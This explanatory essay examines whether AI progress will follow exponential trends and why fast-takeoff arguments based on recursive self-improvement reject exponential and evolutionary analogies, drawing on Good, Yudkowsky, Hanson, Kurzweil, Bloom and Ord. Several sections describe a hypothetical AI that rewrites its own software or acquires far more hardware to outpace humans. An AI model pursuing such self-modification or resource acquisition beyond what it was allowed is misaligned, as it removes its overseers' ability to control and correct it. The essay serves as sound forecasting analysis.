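# Exponential growth and natural selection as models of AI progress, and why fast-takeoff arguments reject them

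## The two premises and the claim of a fast takeoff

A takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) roughly as capable as a human to AI far more capable than any human. Forecasters disagree about how long this would take. Proponents of a fast takeoff argue that it would take far less time than past rates of progress suggest. Nearly all their arguments rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. The statistician I. J. Good expected this process to cause a runaway rise in machine intelligence, which he called an "intelligence explosion."

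Forecasts of steadier progress often start from one of two premises. The first is that AI capability grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. Anyone who accepts this premise can measure how long capability has taken to double so far and project the same doubling time up to and beyond human-level AI.

The second premise is that natural selection, which produced human intelligence, is a guide to how AI will develop. Some people infer that engineers will reach powerful AI through many small changes, because evolution built minds that way. Others infer that powerful AI will take a long time, because evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain.

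People who argue for a fast takeoff reject both premises. They argue that human researchers have set the pace of progress until now, so the growth rate will change once AI does the research. They also argue that natural selection is a blind search that the organisms it produces almost never improve, whereas an AI system can work on the design of AI. Neither objection settles how fast a takeoff would be, and the growth rate could fall instead of rising.

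### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant. In superexponential growth, the percentage rises and the doubling time gets shorter. Singular growth is superexponential growth whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date, and hyperbolic growth is the best-known example. The table shows three quantities that start at 1.

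| Years elapsed | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every year | Singular: doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1.875 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | – |

After *t* years the linear quantity is 1 + *t*, the exponential one is 2 to the power *t*, and the singular one is 2/(2 − *t*), which is a hyperbola. The singular quantity doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on. These times add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and the singularity comes at the two-year mark. The singular quantity's growth rate is proportional to its size, rising from 50 per cent a year at the start, when the quantity is 1, to 200 per cent a year when it reaches 4.

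All three quantities equal 2 after one year. Halfway through that year, the singular one is the smallest, at 1.33, while the other two are at 1.41 and 1.5. Data from a short period can therefore look much the same under very different laws of growth.

Growth can be superexponential without being singular. Suppose the *n*th doubling takes 12/*n* months, so the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. The doubling times keep shrinking, but their sum has no upper limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. Even so, after ten years it has doubled about 12,000 times, compared with ten times for the exponential quantity in the table.

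No real quantity reaches infinity, because it runs into some real-world limit first and the equation stops applying. The practical question is how far the steep part of the curve extends. *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities*, a post that maps the disagreements about takeoff, frames this as whether feedback would make AI capabilities grow roughly hyperbolically "across a sufficient range", presumably before they level off near some fundamental limit.

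### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, usually dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

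In a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, Good also called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but its failure doesn't refute his argument, because none of the argument's steps contains a date, a growth rate or a curve. The argument requires a machine that is good enough at design to build a next machine that is better at it.

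The word "unquestionably" is the weak point, because each machine might design a better one while the improvements shrink at every step and the series levels off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known advocates of the intelligence explosion, made this the central problem of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He called it the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment: how much further a mind improves by using its gains in intelligence to become more intelligent. He set out three possible outcomes.

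In an "intelligence fizzle", exponentially greater effort produces only linear gains, and self-improvement peters out almost immediately. Even millions of artificial copies of a great mathematician would achieve little more than a single copy would. In an "intelligence combustion", AI takes over a growing share of the world's mental work and the economy's growth rate climbs gradually, but each AI contributes only a small part of total progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

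The remaining outcome is an intelligence explosion, also called a "hard takeoff" or "FOOM", in which the first system to get sustained returns rewrites its own software or acquires far more hardware. It can do this quickly because it does not have to wait for anyone to build a new chip factory. Yudkowsky argued that humans have never been able to use the gains from agriculture, science or computing to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better basic algorithms for thought, so past growth only shows what happens without such improvements. An AI could make them, so he expected its growth curve to run well above the human one.

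The argument has since become more modest. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replaced the ultraintelligent machine with AI systems that carry out the whole cycle of AI research, from posing questions and designing experiments to testing the resulting models. It concludes that feedback loops "could" overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. Good was certain of his conclusion, but this one is a possibility that measurements can help assess.

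### Three schools that share a word

People confuse fast-takeoff arguments with the exponential premise in large part because the word "singularity" has been used for several different forecasts. Yudkowsky sorted these forecasts into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

He named one school Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so people are wrong to expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives. In the strong version, change follows smooth, typically exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The leading advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of a "law of accelerating returns". According to the reference page on the subject at LessWrong, a discussion site,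 he dates the singularity to 2045.

The Event Horizon school starts from the fact that human brains have produced all technological progress so far. It claims that once technology produces something smarter, the future will be different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky credited this view to the writer Vernor Vinge and said it was the original meaning of "singularity".

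The Intelligence Explosion school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, holds that minds smarter than humans would use their intelligence to create still smarter minds. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress then moves at the speed of transistors rather than neurons and reaches superintelligence before meeting physical limits. Yudkowsky added that this progress need not follow a smooth exponential curve.

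He argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the long-running regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about the year 2099. Making any such prediction contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim. Extending the old trend also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which holds that progress after that point would run faster than the trend. The dispute over the exponential premise is therefore about whether a trend that human engineers produced can be extrapolated past the point when they stop producing it.

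The other two strong claims also conflict, since the claim that superintelligence will arrive before physical limits slow progress is a prediction about superhuman minds, which the Event Horizon claim rules out. Yudkowsky responded in his later paper with the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its individual moves, or they would have been that good at chess themselves, but they could foresee that it would win. Someone may similarly be able to predict where a process of self-improvement ends up without knowing the steps, so the Event Horizon claim seems too strong as stated.

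"Accelerating" can refer to a rising yearly gain or a rising percentage growth rate. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year adds 1, then 2, then 4, so its yearly gain grows while its percentage growth rate stays constant. If technology changes faster today than it did 500 years ago, its growth could therefore be exponential or steeper, and the acceleration alone does not show that the percentage growth rate has risen.

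Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the clearest distinction between the schools. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a survey that Yudkowsky recommended as a compact overview, they argued for an intelligence explosion while explicitly not assuming that Moore's law would continue, that technological trends would be exponential, or that AI progress would accelerate. Because their argument does not rely on trends, it cannot predict when an intelligence explosion would happen.

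Critics often overlook that the argument for a fast takeoff doesn't depend on extrapolating exponential growth. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* treats takeoff as an exponential curve extended too far. It first objects that growth in processing power made the growth of AI possible and that Moore's law is reaching its limits. This is a good objection to the first premise and to forecasts based on it, but it leaves the argument that Muehlhauser and Salamon defended largely untouched. The essay also claims that the limits will bind when AI reaches about the human level of knowledge, give or take an order of magnitude. This claim is relevant to an intelligence explosion because it concerns how far AI could advance beyond us. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, addresses the right claim from the outset, that machine intelligence will grow at a rapidly accelerating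 rate. On this reading, advocates have to argue for acceleration, which is consistent with Muehlhauser and Salamon's refusal to assume it.

### Speed, shape and jumps

People who ask whether AI takeoff will be fast or slow may want to know how quickly AI improves, what shape the curve has, or whether progress jumps. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others.

Exponential growth can be slow or fast. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) compares a savings account at 1 per cent interest with computing power that grows by 60 per cent a year. Both grow exponentially, but the savings take about 70 years to double and the computing power about a year and a half. Nobody with such a savings account experiences a "wealth explosion". The post rules out faster-than-exponential growth in machine intelligence, so on that view the remaining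 dispute is about the size of a constant growth rate.

Yudkowsky's more alarming example is the first human-made critical fission reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in December 1942 in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction needed them to keep growing. Its output therefore doubled only every two minutes, and Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would be exponential in both cases, but 1,200 times as fast in the second. Fermi knew which rate to expect because he understood how the neutrons behaved; he could not have learned it from earlier instrument readings.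 Yudkowsky said he meant the pile as an illustration and not as an argument by analogy, which is wise, since physicists had a theory of fission and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

A fast takeoff does not require machines smarter than people. Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains, and found that it would double in size within months. Yudkowsky distinguished this general economic speedup from an intelligence explosion, because nothing in the model is more intelligent than an existing human or invents anything that is.

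A jump, or discontinuity, is a sudden gain far ahead of the earlier trend. If one discovery multiplied the yearly doubler in the table by 50 overnight, it would add more than five years of ordinary progress at once, but the quantity would still double every year before and after. The singular quantity, by contrast, grows past any finite size before the end of its second year without ever jumping. *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities* accordingly treats a discontinuity without self-improvement separately from an intelligence explosion. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses "fast continuous takeoff" for superexponential growth without a break, but notes that people use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "FOOM" interchangeably.

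The word "slow" has caused more confusion because it has been used in two senses. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, and "fast" for one that lasts minutes, hours or days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used "slow" for a takeoff in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so even his slow takeoff would include a faster doubling than any on record.

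*slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues against this second usage and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast". Its author weakly suspects that a smooth takeoff would on average come sooner in calendar time than a sharp one, because AI would contribute to AI development from early on, while in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies it to that work until near the end. Some commenters object that the new terms are also confusing, since progress driven purely by larger machines could be smooth and still be over very soon. One commenter would rather state the time between AI that can triple the labour going into research and AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete.

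## What the exponential premise assumes

The best evidence for the exponential premise comes from computer hardware. Transistor counts have doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. To predict a date for human-level AI from this trend, a forecaster also needs an estimate of how much computing a mind requires and some reason to think that AI improves along with hardware.

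In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked back over thirty years of computer vision and found that each new skill had needed roughly ten times the computing power of the one before. A computer that ran one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could track a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow complex grey patches, at 100 MIPS a road. At 1,000 MIPS it could map the space around it coarsely, and at 10,000 MIPS it could find objects in a cluttered scene. Moravec compared the human retina with vision programs that do similar work and concluded that matching it takes about 1,000 MIPS. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once that much computing power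 cost about $1,000, which at the pace of the late 1990s would happen in the 2020s.

The hardware half of this forecast held up well for many years. Grace (2015) found computing prices "pretty consistent" with Moravec's graph. She read the graph as implying a price of about $1 for a billion operations per second in 2015, and her own estimate was $3. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a threefold error puts the forecast off by only 19 months.

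Much of the premise's appeal comes from its tolerance for errors in estimating the brain's computing power. If Moravec's estimate were ten times too low, his date would slip by little more than three years at one doubling a year. Errors in the growth rate matter far more, since a thousandfold gain takes ten years if power doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two.

### Kurzweil's law

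In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) tried to explain why there should be a curve like the one Moravec projected. He argued that any evolutionary process builds on its own results, using the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. In his account, DNA made it possible to record the results of evolutionary experiments. The body plans of the Cambrian explosion then allowed organs such as the brain to evolve quickly. Eventually humans evolved, with rational thought and opposable thumbs, and their tools began to change much faster than their genes.

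Kurzweil called technology a continuation of biological evolution and treated the history of both as one accelerating series. The first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a fundamental change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. The series is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on which events count as steps, and people know far more about recent events.

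Kurzweil connects the two premises that advocates of a fast takeoff reject by arguing that technology grows exponentially because it is a later stage of evolution. But he also holds that evolution keeps improving its own methods, and they deny that natural selection does this.

Kurzweil, who is often cited for steady exponential growth, claimed that the growth was itself speeding up. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Moravec saw the same curve in his own data and labelled his graph "faster than exponential". Both men measured computing per dollar, which improves with faster circuits and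 better designs as well as with more transistors, while the transistor count alone kept doubling every two years.

Kurzweil attributed the bend to growing spending. He assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*, the stock of knowledge about building computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing people do. With constant spending, d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, which gives ordinary exponential growth. But spending on computation, *N*, was also growing exponentially, so the equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is then *kN*, which rises as fast as spending does.

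The result is a "double exponential", which is superexponential but not singular. The solution printed in the essay simplifies to a milder curve, an exponential of *t*², but the formula Kurzweil fitted to the data is a true double exponential. He said that growth rates would stay finite and that his Singularity would look like a rupture only to people with today's minds. In the fitted formula, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or about 13 per cent per decade, so the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. Over ten years or so this is hard to distinguish from a steady exponential, so Kurzweil departs from the premise only in long forecasts.

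Using the formula, he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. He also warned that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and expected researchers to get the software of intelligence mainly by scanning and copying the brain. Researchers built the AI systems of the 2020s differently, so a good hardware forecast is not evidence that he understood how the software would develop.

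### What holds a growth rate steady

In Kurzweil's equation, growth is proportional to resources. A field that receives 18 times the resources should therefore grow 18 times as fast. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested an equation of the same form on Moore's law, with research effort in place of spending on computation. They started from an identity:

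growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity here means the percentage growth that one researcher produces. If it stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by adding up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then dividing it by the wages of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, while chip density kept doubling about every two years, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. Research productivity must therefore have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year. At that rate it halves about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort each decade to keep chip density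 growing at the same rate.

The size of the fall depends on whose research counts. It is a factor of 8 under a narrow definition of semiconductor research and 26 under a broad one. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. The authors admit they could have missed some early research, which would exaggerate the fall. They tried to avoid this by including firms that are no longer prominent, and an error would have to be enormous to remove an eightfold decline. Farming shows a similar pattern. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research effort rose by a factor of between 3 and more than 25, depending on the crop and the kind of research counted.

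A steady exponential can therefore result from rapidly growing inputs and falling returns. It looks the same on a chart as one that needs no extra inputs, but the two would behave differently if the inputs stopped growing. Suppose rising density lowers research productivity because the easier improvements run out. The figures above then imply that if the chip industry had held its research effort at its 2014 level, density would have kept rising, but its doubling time would have gone from two years to four in about 15 years.

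Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in this account. By its count, chips had gone through 25 doublings since the early 1970s and become 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add 32 million times as many transistors as the first, so *Must-Read* finds it unsurprising that it takes more people. On that count, each researcher adds over a million times as many transistors as before. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But the objection doesn't help someone who extrapolates exponentials. If constant effort shouldn't be expected to produce constant percentage growth, a forecaster who expects such growth needs to say where the growing effort will come from.

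*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, breaks the growth of AI's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) into three yearly factors. Hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. If investment stopped growing and nothing else changed, the yearly factor would fall to 4.5 and the doubling time would lengthen from about three and a half months to five and a half. Growth would still be exponential and fast, but a ten-year projection at the old rate would be too high by a factor of nearly 10,000.

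### The same progress in different units

More effective compute doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more capability. If each new skill needs ten times the computing power of the previous one, as it roughly did in Moravec's examples, exponential growth in hardware produces linear growth in the number of skills. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential compute will lead to linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between. The question is hard to answer partly because capability has no natural unit.

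Chess does have an accepted unit, the Elo rating, but the problem remains. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds that one beats the other, and a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies those odds by ten. The table ignores draws and follows a chess program that gains 50 points every year against an opponent whose strength never changes.

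| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 24 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 32 | +1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo lead grows linearly, while the odds grow exponentially, doubling about every 2.4 years. The chance of winning follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off near 100 per cent. All three columns describe the same program playing the same games, so the claim that chess programs improve exponentially is true or false only for a given measure.

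Ord's other example is mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. A system that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right fails once in ten tasks on average. At 99 per cent it fails once in a hundred, and at 100 per cent it never fails, so its mean time between failures is infinite. If reliability rises from 90 per cent by one percentage point a year, the average number of tasks per failure after *t* years is 100/(10 − *t*), a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year ten. Progress that is linear in one unit can therefore be singular growth in another, and here the singularity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes at one kind of task.

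The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon, reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Ord notes that a time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, however long they were. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning from experience.

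Forecasting is still possible. Predicting 400 more Elo points in eight years is the same as predicting tenfold better odds by then, and the prediction can be right in either form. The choice of measure matters when a forecaster extrapolates a straight line, because a line through percentages gives a different forecast from a line through Elo points. Someone who extrapolates an exponential has chosen a scale, and should have a reason for that choice beyond the good fit so far.

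### The S-curve objection

The most common reply to any exponential forecast is that exponentials turn out to be S-curves. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. The standard equation for this, logistic growth, takes the exponential equation and subtracts a braking term:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

Here *A* is the growing quantity and *K* is its ceiling. When *A* is 1 per cent of the ceiling, the brake lowers the growth rate by 1 per cent, which is too little to notice in noisy data. When *A* is half the ceiling, the brake halves the growth rate. This is the inflection point, after which the yearly gain shrinks. In the next table, three quantities start at 1 and double every year at first.

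| Years elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 999 |

After five years the quantities differ by about 3 per cent at most, although one will level off at 1,000 and another has no limit. Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling because it has hardly begun to affect them. The first five years therefore give little support to predictions of either endless exponential growth or an imminent plateau.

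Kurzweil agreed that every technology follows an S-curve, and expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to carry the growth of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each had taken over as the one before it reached its limits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. Moravec added that engineers had already announced the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s, with detailed and sensible reasons, when the finest features were about 3 micrometres wide. Progress then sped up, because research laboratories had had solutions for years and the money to develop them arrived once the industry needed them.

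This track record is good, but it does not guarantee a successor every time. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which climbed through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply the same idea to AI. They suggest that a model's time horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning (training a model to work through a problem in steps), and that each follows an S-curve. The product can look exponential as one curve flattens and the other climbs, until the last one levels off. Growth after that requires another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge whether one is coming.

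They also fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, and found that its inflection point had already passed, in June 2025. METR had put it far in the future. The choice of scale matters here too, because METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, so every doubling counts equally, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, which lets the few longest horizons dominate. They say that data alone cannot rule out either curve and that continued exponential growth is plausible. Alexander nevertheless puts their curve at the top of a list of plateaus predicted too early, because the next model released after their analysis did not follow it. The list also includes repeated official forecasts that yearly solar power installations were about to level off, and repeated United Nations projections that the fall in birth rates was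 about to slow.

The S-curve objection is correct that no AI trend continues forever, but this has no bearing on whether a trend will continue for the next three years unless we know something about where the ceiling is. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can forecast when an epidemic will peak, long before its growth slows. An AI forecaster would need comparable knowledge of how much more data, money, electricity and chips AI development can use before they run out. Even a correctly estimated ceiling may be too high to matter. If AI levels off at a thousand times human ability, its growth will have followed an S-curve, but it will still have included the rapid rise that people worried about.

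### What an extrapolator may claim

When nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander recommends assuming by default that it will last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law. Counting from 2019, the usual date for the start of the era of scaling up AI models, he estimates that the trend will last about another seven years, with a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two. These estimates are rough, because they change with the starting date and assume that the present is an ordinary moment in the trend, which people who expect a takeoff deny. Still, they are a fairer starting point than the assumption that a trend will level off just because someone has begun to extrapolate it.

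Forecasters know some of what drives AI progress, and they can use that knowledge to do better than Lindy's law. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's 2026 update, reports that time horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027. The reason is that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power that goes into reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a share can't keep multiplying once it is a sizable fraction of the total. This forecast might be wrong, but forecasters can check it against spending as well as the curve.

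An extrapolator may therefore fairly claim that a trend on a named measure will continue as long as its causes stay as they are. For AI, those causes include investment that multiplies every year, a supply of new ideas, and human researchers who do most of the work. This claim is the default, so anyone who expects something different has to name a cause that will change and give evidence that the change will be large. People who expect a slowdown usually name money, data or electricity, while those who expect a fast takeoff name the researchers, whom AI would replace. The smoothness of the past curve doesn't refute either group, because those causes had not yet changed during the period it covers.

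## Why self-improvement would change the growth rate

Someone who expects a fast takeoff has to explain why handing research over to AI would do more than add researchers. Yudkowsky gave an influential answer in 2008, in essays for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, who disagreed with him there. He argued that growth would no longer follow its old curve. That claim has much better support than his bolder one, that a self-improving AI would either stall or quickly move far ahead of us, with almost nothing in between.

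### The optimizer behind the curve

Yudkowsky starts from the optimization process, meaning anything that reliably finds rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. If you shuffled the parts of a car at random, you would almost never get something you could travel in. Natural selection and human engineers both find such designs, so both are optimization processes. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), he separates the object level, which is whatever the process improves, from the meta level, which is the process itself.

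His first premise is that nearly all past progress came from optimizers whose own design hardly changed. He means natural selection, which organisms almost never alter, and the human brain, which produced all our technology. Writing and science help people think, but they change the brain itself very little. The person who discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities based on evidence, did not then start reasoning perfectly by it. Advice to test ideas by experiment would not help a chimpanzee, because it only helps someone who already has a human brain.

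Progress sped up even though the optimizer stayed the same, because each discovery makes others possible. Yudkowsky compares this to a search that jumps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones, so the search keeps reaching better places without any change in its ability to jump. A curve of past progress therefore shows what one kind of optimizer achieved as its discoveries accumulated, and would have looked different with another kind.

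The last premise is that AI research by AI would change the optimizer. Writing a chess program leaves an AI unchanged. It might take similar work to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, but the AI could then install that algorithm and start its next task with a better memory. It could also build the algorithm into a successor, which Ord also counts as recursive self-improvement. In both cases, research improves the ability to do research, so Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect the old curve to continue.

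### Power in, improvement out

Yudkowsky told Hanson that he should plot improvement against the optimization power put in, rather than plotting progress against time as forecasters usually do. He illustrated the difference with a bond whose owner either spends the interest or uses it to buy more bonds. The table assumes a $100 bond that pays 10 per cent a year.

| Years | Total interest if the owner spends it | Total interest if the owner reinvests it |
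|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 |
| 3 | $30 | $33 |
| 10 | $100 | $159 |
| 30 | $300 | $1,645 |
| 50 | $500 | $11,639 |

Both owners earn $10 a year on every $100 they have invested, so their graphs of annual interest against money invested follow the same straight line, and only their graphs against time differ. Someone who had watched the first owner for 30 years would know exactly how the bond worked. But if that owner then began to reinvest the interest, a forecast that extended the old graph against time would underestimate the interest earned over the next 30 years by a factor of more than five.

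Reinvesting a bond's interest turns its linear growth into exponential growth. Much technological progress is already roughly exponential, so a similar change there might make it faster than exponential. When he was younger, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if computing power doubled every eighteen months and computers did the research. If research runs as fast as the computers do and every doubling takes the same amount of research, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. By 2008 he thought this calculation terribly naive, because research doesn't work that way, but he still believed that the future contains a feedback loop that the past did not.

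He also thought that the size of the change should depend on its cause. If a series of drugs each added five IQ points, he could believe that the world economy would double about every seven years, because the drugs would barely change the structure of the brain. He expected a much larger change from a self-improving AI that thought millions of times faster than people. He complained that Hanson predicted the economy would double every month in either case. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional because he did not know which innovation would come next, and that he was not claiming every innovation would produce the same rate.

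Yudkowsky's graph is harder to draw than the one it replaces because optimization power, unlike time, has no unit of measurement. He conceded that his argument was "still mere analogic reasoning" and could support qualitative predictions at best.

### Whether the optimizer was ever constant

The essay describes history as a series of optimizers that each exerted a constant pressure. If "pressure" means total research effort, this is wrong about technology, because research effort in the chip industry rose 18-fold.

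In later essays from the same year, Yudkowsky argued that the speed of improvement depends on how many good improvements are within easy reach of the current design, how many resources go into the search, and how much searching those resources allow. On this account, farming greatly increased the resources and left only the brain's design unchanged. It eventually supported a hundred times as many people, and its surpluses fed specialists, though poor nutrition may have made brains work slightly worse.

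The correction strengthens the modest claim, because if progress always depended on how much research people did, a technology that can supply far more research should change the pace of progress. But it also makes an explosion look harder. Some of the past acceleration came from adding people and machines, so the returns on each unit of effort were worse than the curve over time suggests, and a self-improving AI would face those worse returns.

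Other readers argued that self-improvement had begun long ago. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, pointed out that computers had been helping to design better computers for decades. He added that people think with the aid of culture and machines, so the combination of people, culture and machines had already been improving itself. Yudkowsky answered that inventing farming differs from rewriting one's own source code, and that anyone who expects the two to behave alike has to argue for it.

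Tyler's point counts against a sudden change in the growth rate. The rate changes gradually if AI takes over research one task at a time. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, and the rest has to wait for them, research as a whole can run at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. But his point doesn't support a constant growth rate, since he expected the loop to run much faster once people dropped out of it.

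### Hanson's test against history

Hanson objected to the division into levels. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), he read Yudkowsky as ranking innovations by how much they raise growth rates. New kinds of optimizer, such as natural selection, human culture or AI, would rank first, followed by improvements to an existing optimizer, such as sex or science, and then by ordinary innovations that make others possible. Hanson said Yudkowsky had given no theoretical argument for this ranking, but that it made predictions about the past.

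Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, threadlike microbes 3.5 billion, complex single cells 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction 1.1 billion and multicellular animals 0.6 billion. Perhaps two of them improved natural selection itself, and none introduced a new optimizer. He admitted that the fossil record is too poor for a strict test.

Hanson trusted the evidence from human history more. The arrival of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar factors, whereas the ranking implies that the arrival of humans mattered far more than the other two. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote was little use to farmers. Hanson thought farming more likely came about because people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. He also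 doubted that scientific thinking caused the industrial revolution, because it had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

Hanson concluded from this that an AI system able to change its own design may lack the wisdom to change it usefully, so gaining that ability might not be especially dramatic.

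Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into the essay, and that he had not been thinking about farming when he wrote it. He also objected to measuring improvement by population or production. For example, a new kind of wolf might hunt 20 per cent better but burn 10 per cent more energy. If the supply of rabbits is limited, these wolves can replace the old ones while the total number of wolves falls. He would rather measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one. He added that changes to the optimizer are rare, so most big events in the record should be ordinary innovations, some of them with huge effects. Growth could even speed up exponentially without any change to the optimizer.

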